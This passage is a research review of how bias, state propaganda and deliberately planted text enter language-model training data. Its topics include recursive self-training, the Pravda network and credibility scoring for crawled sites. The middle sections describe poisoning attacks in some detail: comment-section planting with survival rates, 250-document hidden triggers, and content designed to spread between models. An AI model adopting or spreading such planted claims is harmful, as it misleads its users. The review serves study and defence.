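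The weakness of masking is consistent with what De-Arteaga and colleagues found. A biography that mentions weight-loss surgery and a husband still carries information about gender after its pronouns are removed. Masking can also remove facts the model needs, such as the name of the country in an answer about that country's inheritance law.

The other two methods would be hard to transfer to examples based on web pages. Li and colleagues knew which examples were suspect because they had generated them. In an entirely synthetic dataset, every example would carry the same warning, which would not help the model tell good examples from bad ones. A warning based on the source page might help more, but the developer would first have to judge that page. The loss method needs a trusted set of human-written text to match. If the source pages served as that set, training would pull the model towards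 any slant the pages had.

### Five rounds on a model's own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, balanced by profession (28 in total) but not by gender. They first trained the model on these biographies, then ran five rounds of generation and training. The model learned to predict the next word of each biography, as in pre-training, without separate instructions and answers.

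The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so it produced about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it was given three human biographies and wrote a new one. The researchers also compared two ways of training. In recursive training, each round continued training the model from the previous round. In what they call iterative training, each round trained a fresh copy of the starting model on text generated by the latest model.

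Their main measure of bias is the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a biography and chooses between the right profession and a similar one, such as attorney or paralegal. The researchers calculate the share of correct answers for men and for women in each profession and combine the differences:

*gap = √(average over professions of (men's accuracy − women's accuracy)²)*

A gap of zero would mean that the model recognised men and women equally often in every profession. Because the differences are squared, large ones count for much more than small ones, and the total doesn't show which gender the model recognised more often.

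The second measure, the SoFA score, comes from Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bias Probing*. It compares how likely a model finds the same stereotype about different groups, for instance "can't drive" after "women" and after "men". It relies on perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

*SoFA = average over stereotypes of the variance, across groups, of log₁₀(perplexity of group and stereotype / perplexity of group alone)*

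Dividing by the perplexity of the group's name corrects for some names being rarer than others. A score of zero means the stereotype is equally likely for every group.

With seeded generation and recursive training, the equal-opportunity gap rose from 13.18 percentage points to 19.38 over the five rounds, and the SoFA score rose from 0.509 to 1.020. Since SoFA is a variance, this doubling means the typical spread between groups grew by about 40%.

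Much of the rise in the gap came from attorneys and nurses, who by the published figures account for about two thirds of the net increase in the squared differences. After five rounds, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, and female nurses 43 points more often than male ones. The alternative answer was "paralegal" for attorneys and "physician" for nurses, so the model's mistakes followed stereotypes.

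Other changes look more like chance. For fashion and other models, the difference went from 21 points in favour of women in round four to 24 points in favour of men in round five. The published tables give one figure for each setting without a margin of error, so small changes between rounds mean little.

### Does fairness worsen first?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear, such as a falling score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Growing bias would then be an early warning. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap followed by the MMLU score. Round 0 is the model after its first pass of training on the human-written biographies, and the second column shows the results of simply training it on them again.

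| Round | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.31 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 | 17.51 / 42.16 | 16.39 / 41.49 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.19 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 | 17.40 / 40.26 | 16.44 / 40.68 |
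| 3 | 12.44 / 36.29 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 | 14.15 / 39.94 | 18.15 / 39.83 |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.57 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 | 18.34 / 39.27 | 19.66 / 39.42 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 / 32.08 | 13.45 / 24.63 | 17.92 / 39.14 | 18.90 / 37.31 |

The claim fits the first round of seeded, recursive training, when the gap grew by 2.66 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. It fits the later rounds less well, because anyone running ordinary tests would have noticed the model getting worse. By round five, its MMLU score had dropped to 32.08. Guessing would score about 25, so the model had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

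With few-shot generation and recursive training, the gap between men and women rose to 18.82 in round two and then fell to 13.45. This drop did not make the model usefully fairer, because its MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing and its accuracy at naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. For attorneys, the gap shrank from 44 points to almost nothing over the same three rounds. A model that can no longer tell attorneys from paralegals will misclassify men and women alike, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy holds up.

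Few-shot generation with iterative training provides the best support for an early warning. In round four, the model's gap had reached 19.66, even though it named professions correctly 83% of the time, more often than at the start, and had lost less than three points on MMLU.

After four further rounds, the model trained only on human text scored 34.57 on MMLU, and the one with seeded, recursive training scored 33.82. Most of the damage to general knowledge therefore came from repeated training on short biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. The equal-opportunity gaps were very different, at 12.57 for the human-only model and 20.37 for the recursive one, which is the strongest evidence in the study that synthetic text itself adds bias.

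Two of the paper's other arguments are weaker. It contrasts growing bias with perplexity, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded, recursive runs. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only reflect that the synthetic text became more predictable. They also report that the model came to prefer stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs, a test that uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. That preference rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but fell to 55.6% by round five, the same as before any training on biographies. The doubling of the SoFA score has no human-only comparison, so repeated training on narrow text could explain part of it.

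### Whether each round adds more bias

Li and colleagues also ran several rounds of fine-tuning, mixing new human biographies with an equal number of synthetic ones from the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round, and the model picked Arabic candidates less and less often. The model's accuracy at naming professions eventually fell for both genders.

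Such growth does not always occur. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or mystical bliss, and then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. When every round started from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents, often in models whose writing was deteriorating, such as one that had learned to believe in luck and ended up producing little but lucky emojis.

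The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. When each round of training continued from the previous round's model, the trait could grow steadily while the text stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted each round from the original model.

This is consistent with some of the biography study's results. With seeded generation and iterative training, the equal-opportunity gap jumped in round one and then fluctuated without a clear trend. In the few-shot version, it kept growing until round four, so a fresh start does not always prevent the gap from growing. Roe and colleagues also planted the traits they studied, using small datasets, whereas a gender stereotype is reinforced throughout a model's earlier training.

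The first round matters most for a developer who makes one dataset from web pages and trains on it once. Growth in bias over many rounds matters if the new model's answers end up on the web and are later used as source documents.

### What the human biographies added

In the biography study, training on human biographies from the web raised the equal-opportunity gap from 10.32 to 13.18 before any synthetic text was introduced. This increase was almost half as large as the further increase over five rounds of seeded, recursive training. The model recognised male and female attorneys equally well before this training, but after one pass through the web biographies it did 20.5 points better on the men.

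The pages' content may not have caused the whole change. More passes through the same biographies did not widen the gap further, and for some professions the first pass narrowed it. To separate the effect of the content from the side effects of training, researchers could train a second model on the same biographies with the genders swapped. If the content is responsible, the differences should shrink or reverse.

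Li and colleagues compare every result with a baseline model trained only on human-written biographies, which they call "unbiased". They balanced the numbers of men and women, but this does not necessarily remove differences in how the biographies describe them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and showed that gender could still be guessed from biographies without names or pronouns. Any such slant in Li and colleagues' biographies is already in the baseline, so their study measures only what the synthetic text adds.

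### The missing experiment

Neither study varied the reliability of its sources. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the bias came from the prompts and the model's own associations. In the biography study, it came from the model's output and one fixed collection of web pages. Seeded generation resembles document-grounded synthesis, since the model continues a real page, but the study did not compare reliable pages with unreliable ones.

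In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on human text, had the models write new texts, and repeated this for 20 generations. They varied the human text they started with, using Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Whether a political leaning grew, shrank or reversed depended on the leaning of the human posts. Quality also fell less when the human text was better written. But the quality scores were a language model's ratings of short texts and didn't measure whether the texts were true. The models also wrote from what they had learned in training, without a source page in the prompt.

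*DESIGNER* (2025) compares books and web pages as sources of training data. Its developers used the same method to generate questions from each source, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The model trained on the book data did only slightly better on most benchmarks, and the developers concluded that their method works well even with poorer sources. That may be true for reasoning skills, which a model can learn from a flawed text, but the comparison reveals little about whether the model has absorbed a false claim or a slant.

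*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a case from ordinary practice. The developers took question-and-answer pairs that a search system had written from retrieved pages and reused them for training. They noticed that answers about the age of someone who had died kept including the dates of birth and death, and they warn that a model trained on these answers may give a lifespan when a user asks for an age. The fault came from the way the system wrote answers, not from the pages.

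An experiment on source reliability could start with 1,000 factual claims. For each claim, researchers would prepare two pages of similar length and style, one with the true claim and one with a false version. They would then use a model to generate two datasets from these pages. The first would use the false pages for claims 1 to 500 and the true pages for the rest, and the second would reverse this. The generating model, prompt and filter would stay the same. After fine-tuning a copy of one model on each dataset, the researchers would ask both copies about all 1,000 claims in new wording. They would compare the two copies' answers on the same claim, so it wouldn't matter that some claims are harder than others.

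Suppose the generating model repeats the false claim from 600 of the 1,000 false pages, and 500 of those examples survive the filter. The trained models then give the false answer to 250 questions when they learned from the false page, and to 80 of the same questions when they learned from the true one. The false pages would cause 170 extra false answers per 1,000 claims. Researchers could also use the counts at each step to see where a remedy could help most.

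The 80 errors in the other condition matter too, because generating models also make their own mistakes. In *Continually self-improving AI*, a judge model found factual errors in 1.81% of 10,000 real documents, but in 15.09% and 8.65% of two synthetic samples of the same size. The experiment would therefore need a third dataset, generated without any pages, to show how many errors the generating model produces from memory. A fourth model, trained on the raw pages, would show whether turning a page into questions and answers changes how likely a model is to learn a false claim.

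More accurate training text does not always make a model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained Mistral 7B to write biographies. When they used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, 54.9% of the trained model's claims about new people were correct. When they used the model's own biographies, keeping only claims that Wikipedia supported, the figure was 69.5%. It rose to 76.6% when they instead kept the claims that the model's internal state indicated were true, although this training data was less accurate. One likely reason is that training a model on unfamiliar facts makes it more likely to make claims beyond what it has learned. The researchers also had to keep the number of claims per example equal, because longer answers tend to contain more errors.

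A model might reject a false claim about a famous battle but accept one about a minor drug, so the 1,000 claims should include both well-known and obscure facts. Training on confident false answers might also make the model overconfident about everything else, so the test should cover related subjects that appear in neither dataset.

To test for slant, the researchers would need different pages, in two accurate versions that differ only in what they emphasise, such as a landlords' and a tenants' account of the same rent law. They would measure which side the trained model's answers favour, including on housing questions the pages never mention, instead of counting false answers.

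Real corpora usually contain several pages on a subject, so a further version could mix true and false pages about the same claim, with 5%, 20% or 50% of them false. These experiments would not need enormous resources, since Li and colleagues got measurable effects from 3,600 examples and an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers could then replace the prepared pages with real ones chosen by a retriever, and test whether it picks unreliable pages more often than chance.

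## Evidence on planted propaganda and poisoned pages

People write most slanted web pages for human readers and presumably believe what they write. Governments also publish large amounts of text to persuade people, and crawlers collect that text too. Some groups now post text to change what AI models say. Security researchers call this data poisoning when it targets a model's training data.

Ordinary political slant, the kind Ceron and colleagues counted, is spread over many subjects, whereas planted text tends to repeat a few claims about a narrow subject. Planted text can therefore be rare in a corpus and still make up much of its text on that subject.

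### State media in training corpora

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A program compared the five-word sequences in these articles with those in each CulturaX document. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.2, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

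About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocks state outlets by web address would miss most of this text.

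Counting pages by web address gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for the websites of state and public broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. These sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. That is close to 12% of 1.64%, although the two studies used different corpora and different lists of sites.

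The share is far higher in languages with little text on the web. State media supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards. Not all state media is propaganda. All the state-media pages in Nynorsk came from outlets with editorial independence, while just under 60% of those in Uyghur and Belarusian came from outlets that the study classes as controlled.

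In English, state media made up no more than about 0.6% of the pages in any crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers, the same trend that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found among reliable news sites. The exact figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. The study applies 2025 ratings to every year, and these class the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

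Waight and colleagues tested how state media affects a model by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an old and fairly small model from Meta, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents and then fine-tuning it in English. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model called China a democratic country.

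All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, so part of the change came from Chinese text in general or from the extra training. Scripted news had the largest effect, which is the study's best evidence that the state's own wording matters. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to influence.

The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

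In another test, research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was unrelated to China. State media may not fully explain this difference, because ordinary Chinese writing could also be more favourable to the government than ordinary English writing.

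Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote for Chinese readers, and its text spread to sites that crawlers visit.

### Planting text in comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied what somebody could achieve on purpose, by posting comments on other people's websites. They did not count real propaganda or post anything on live sites. They inserted test comments into saved Common Crawl pages, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, OLMo 3's pre-training corpus. Their estimate has three parts:

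*chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that pass the filters*

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This is twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the estimate assumes that an attacker tries every page in Common Crawl and can post on any page with comments. Of the pages with comments that the researchers counted, only 23% let people post without an account, and website owners may block or delete some comments.

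Besides posting comments, attackers can edit Wikipedia or buy expired web domains that published datasets refer to, as earlier research cited by Graf and colleagues showed. Automated advertising also puts outsiders' material on web pages, but it does not seem to give attackers a way to add text to training data. The saved pages had more than a million advertising slots but contained no text advertisements.

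Graf and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on Dolma 3 text mixed with small amounts of planted text. Despite the paper's title, the planted claims were commercial rather than political, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence when it praised the favoured company than when it praised the rival. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on clean data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the smallest and largest models assigned the favoured company the higher probability, for different shares of planted text.

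| Model | Stage | None | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million parameters | Before fine-tuning | 55.3 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 73.9 |
| 65 million parameters | After fine-tuning | 56.5 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Before fine-tuning | 52.5 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | 51.3 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 |

Tiny amounts of planted text clearly changed the models during pre-training. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger model, where only two or three points remained. Waight and colleagues found a change that persisted after fine-tuning, but they had trained their model on a concentrated block of state media in a different language from the fine-tuning data.

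Earlier research found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and Graf and colleagues use this number to judge how practical an attack would be. Changing a model's preference seems to take more documents. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose in the table was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they tested.

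The fine-tuning data in this experiment was clean. If a developer makes that data from web pages, planted claims can enter during fine-tuning, which otherwise weakens them. Whether they do depends partly on how well they survive rewriting, which Graf and colleagues also measured. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 300 pages with planted comments, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. The claim that one company was better than the other survived on 65.3% of the pages, compared with 1.2% for strings of random characters.

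Rewriting is therefore much better at removing gibberish than plausible false sentences. But planted text may survive less often in a pipeline like CRAFT's, because a model that writes one question per page can ignore a comment at the bottom, while a paraphrase covers the whole page.

### Why planted content rarely spreads through ordinary questions

Planted content could also spread from one model to another when the first generates training data for the second. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, trained models on data with planted content and had them answer ordinary questions, as a developer might do to build a fine-tuning set. Under 0.1% of the synthetic data carried the planted content, even when the attack on the first model had worked well.

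The reason is that ordinary questions seldom touch the planted subject. In one scenario, the attacker wants the model to write only positive comments about Donald Trump, but those comments enter the new dataset only if somebody asks about him. Across four comparisons with large collections of questions, at most 0.24% concerned the subject of an attack. Planting more text in the first model's training data doesn't help the attacker much, because the developer chooses the questions. But Liang and colleagues also show that content designed to spread can defeat this protection.

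Document-grounded synthesis may have less of this protection. This is an inference from how the methods work, and neither Liang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested it. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the generating model has to have learned the planted claim, and a question has to bring it out. When a developer retrieves pages on a subject, the planted page can go straight into the prompt and supply both the subject of the question and the answer, even if the generating model has never seen the claim before.

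Suppose that 0.1% of the pages in a corpus carry a planted false claim about one country's elections, and that pages about those elections make up 1% of the corpus. Then 10% of the pages about the elections carry the claim. A developer who picks 10,000 pages at random will get about 10 with the claim, while one who retrieves 10,000 pages about the elections will get about 1,000. If the claim survives generation as often as it survived paraphrasing, the first dataset will contain about 7 false examples and the second about 650.

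The retriever could raise or lower these numbers, as with any faulty page. The generating model might also recognise the claim as false, but Shah and Ozgur's test gives little reason to rely on this, because one false article misled GPT-5 on most questions.

State media offers a more realistic test of how a slanted page in the prompt affects a model's answers. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four models from 2024 about 251 disputed territories, including Crimea, and gave them retrieved articles from state outlets. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country whose outlets published them. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 settings, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. The paper calls this agreement "factuality", which is debatable for a question about who owns a territory, but the shift towards each government's position doesn't depend on that label.

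Mixing articles from all the countries in a dispute made the models' answers more consistent across languages. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so mixing competing state outlets is a poor substitute for using an independent source.

### Bias in harmless-looking text

Bias can also pass to new models through text that shows no visible sign of it, which makes it harder for a reader to find than a planted claim. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, published in August 2026, measured this effect in stories and computer code. A deliberately biased model wrote the text, and the researchers filtered out any example that referred to the group in question. They then fine-tuned three ordinary models on the rest and tested them on BBQ questions where the right answer is "unknown".

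The study's bias score is much like the one Hu and colleagues used, so it can also rise when a model merely becomes less cautious. After the models were trained on the stories, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Training on code had a smaller effect, with increases of 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. The stereotype of Muslims as dangerous produced the largest increases on average.

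These figures may overstate what a developer would see. Each is the model's highest score at any point in training, and it is compared with the original model's score, not with that of a copy trained on similar text from an unbiased model. Some of the increase could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, if it made the models less willing to answer "unknown". The generating model also generally belonged to the same family as the model trained on its output, which is not always the case in practice.

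The proposed screening method relies on log-linearity, an approximate regularity in how instructions change the probability of a model's responses. Examples that look harmless individually can all lean slightly towards the same bias, and a score based on this regularity can partially detect that shared lean. The researchers present it as a possible screening signal rather than a complete defence.

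Comparing such an example with its source page would not reveal the problem, because the example may contain nothing false or slanted. A developer who uses someone else's synthetic dataset would need to know which model wrote it, but datasets often lack this provenance information.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model, puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles.

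In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Its report popularised the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant for language models. Meduza's *Russian disinformation flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but quotes a NewsGuard statement about the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot that finds a Pravda page through a live search can repeat its claims even if no Pravda text was in its training data.

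In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the grooming explanation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

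The Pravda citations appeared where reliable sources were scarce, in what are known as data voids. Alyukov and colleagues found 14 in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to their own questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they lack better sources, and that more good journalism on neglected subjects would help.

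A data void explains why a planted page gets cited, but it doesn't rule out that someone planted the page to fill the void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes both accidental exposure to false stories and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

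There is now stronger evidence of intent, though for a different Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for sites that look like Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The company built at least three, which their hosting provider later blocked. The plans do not show whether the sites changed any model.

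Newer audits have produced very different figures. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
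|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, ten chatbots | About 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 well-known and obscure claims, four chatbots | 5% supported them |
| Demos, July 2026, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one organisation, five models | About one in six supported or reinforced them |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids, two models | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated them |

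The choice of questions and the definition of "repeat" each account for much of the difference. GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the shares were 48% and about 34%.

Chatbots seem to do better on more widely reported subjects. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and NPR concluded that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too new to be in the models' training data.

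GDI also blocked 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for only one afterwards. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 before and 13 after. The sample is small, but other sites copying the claims, as they copied Chinese state media, could explain the result.

All these audits tested finished chatbots, and their results mostly reflect live search. The evidence about training data is thinner. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found Pravda content in Common Crawl and signs that language models had taken it in. ISD's *Link by link* found links to the network on hundreds of web pages, including pages of mainstream news organisations, and crawlers can follow those links to Pravda content. TildeOpen's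 developers filtered out the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions.

The phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used could show whether a model without web access has memorised Pravda articles. It would be hard to tell whether the text came from the network's own pages, though, because the network copies so much from other outlets. To measure the network's effect on a model, researchers would have to train two copies, one with the network's pages and one without.

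The data-void explanation is less reassuring for developers who make training data from web pages than for chatbot users. Alyukov and colleagues point out that people rarely ask the narrow questions that lead a chatbot to Pravda, but a model that generates questions from a page will base them on whatever the page contains. In GDI's test, Claude reported that it could find no independent confirmation of Russian state media's claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. A model given only the Russian article and instructed to write a question and a short answer would have no other reports to compare it with. It could easily produce "Which village did Russian forces take in July 2026?" and the answer "Volnoye".

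## Tests of filtering and weighting by source

A model that reads only one article about Volnoye can't check the article's claim, but a developer can consider who published the article before giving it to the model. The developer can do this in crawling, by fetching more pages from some sites than from others; in retrieval, by ranking pages from trusted sites higher; and in training, by giving those pages more weight.

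In each place, the developer can drop every page from sites that score below a cut-off (source filtering), or keep all the pages but give more weight to those from better sites (source weighting). In an invented corpus of 10,000 pages, 4,000 come from trusted sites, and 2% of these are faulty. The other 6,000 pages have a fault rate of 7%, so the corpus has 500 faulty pages, or 5%. Keeping only the trusted sites lowers the faulty share to 2% but discards 5,580 of the 9,500 sound pages. Keeping every page but using the trusted ones three times as often in training lowers the faulty share only to 3.7%.

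### Predicting whether a site is credible

Both approaches require a score for each site, and experts have rated only a tiny part of the web. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the missing ratings. They used Common Crawl data from October to December 2024, which covered 45 to 51 million sites a month and more than a billion links between them. Their reference ratings came from a dataset that combines six expert sources into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 news sites.

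To predict a site's score, a language model first converted the text of a few of its pages into a list of numbers. A neural network produced a second list by combining information from sites up to three links away, so a site's score could depend on which sites it linked to and which linked to it. The researchers averaged both lists over the three months to account for change over time, and a second, small network turned the result into a score. The table shows how far the predictions were from the experts' scores on average.

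| Information used | Average error |
|---|---:|
| None (every site gets the average score) | 0.167 |
| Site name only, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Site name and a web search, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.158 |
| Simple link statistics, an earlier method | 0.145 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The paper's summary reports that the error fell from 0.162 to 0.107, but the higher figure comes from GPT-5-mini's guesses from site names, which were hardly better than giving every site the same score. The error was about a quarter lower than that of the earlier link-based method, which the researchers could only partly reconstruct. Most of the improvement came from combining text and links, and the extra months added little.

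An average error of 0.107 is too large for a strict cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, a site that experts rate at 0.78 would fail if its predicted score were too low by the average amount. The largest single error was 0.515, about half the scale. The predictions also reproduce the raters' mistakes, and because the raters judged news sites, the test doesn't measure how well the scores work for medical advice or recipes. The program removes sites with fewer than three links, so the pharmacist's website from the first section might never get a score.

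Kondrup and colleagues also assembled a much larger set of 662,575 sites, each labelled reliable or unreliable. Their best model classified 85% of its test sites correctly, compared with 56% for the earlier method. However, about 650,000 of the labels come from collections made for detecting phishing, in which a fake site imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords. Only 4,818 come from lists about misinformation. A model trained on the misinformation labels alone classified just 47.1% of sites correctly on a test set with all types of site, which is worse than random guessing. Detecting phishing is evidently a different task from detecting false news, and the 85% mostly reflects how well the model detects phishing.

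Link information also goes out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months. A model trained only on November's links classified 74.3% of sites correctly in November but only 54.0% in December. When the model also used the sites' text, its accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 79.2%. A developer would therefore need to update the scores regularly.

### Choosing which sites to crawl

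Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones, and a second study shows how fast the gap has grown. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

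A crawler that obeys robots.txt files loses almost half of the reputable sites and hardly any of the others, which is the opposite of what source filtering is meant to do. A developer could roughly restore the balance by giving each remaining reputable site almost double weight, but the reporting from the lost sites would still be missing.

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) of the Common Crawl Foundation studied how a crawler could make better use of a limited number of page visits. Ostendorff scored about three million pages from 532,628 sites with ten classifiers of the kind that developers use as filters. Differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same site accounted for the rest.

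Pages from the same site tend to get fairly similar scores, so a small sample partly predicts how the rest of the site will score. The share of high-scoring pages in a sample of three correlated at 0.53 with the share among the site's remaining pages, and a sample of five raised the correlation only to 0.57. Ostendorff therefore proposes a crawler that fetches and scores three pages from each site, then crawls the sites with the best samples in full. In simulations with a small budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per visit as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. With larger budgets, the advantage fell to 1.7 times.

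Common Crawl gives priority to sites that are central in the network of links, but centrality was a poor guide to which sites had high-scoring pages. When only 10% of all pages could be crawled, starting with the most central sites produced 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing sites at random, depending on the classifier. Choosing sites with perfect information about each one would have produced 4 to 8 times as many.

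In one real crawl, the share of a site's pages that Common Crawl fetched was almost unrelated to their quality scores (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff estimates that the crawl left out 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already had, many of them from news publishers and scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that the missing pages resemble the fetched ones. Some of these publishers may have barred the crawler, in which case changing the crawl plan would not recover their pages.

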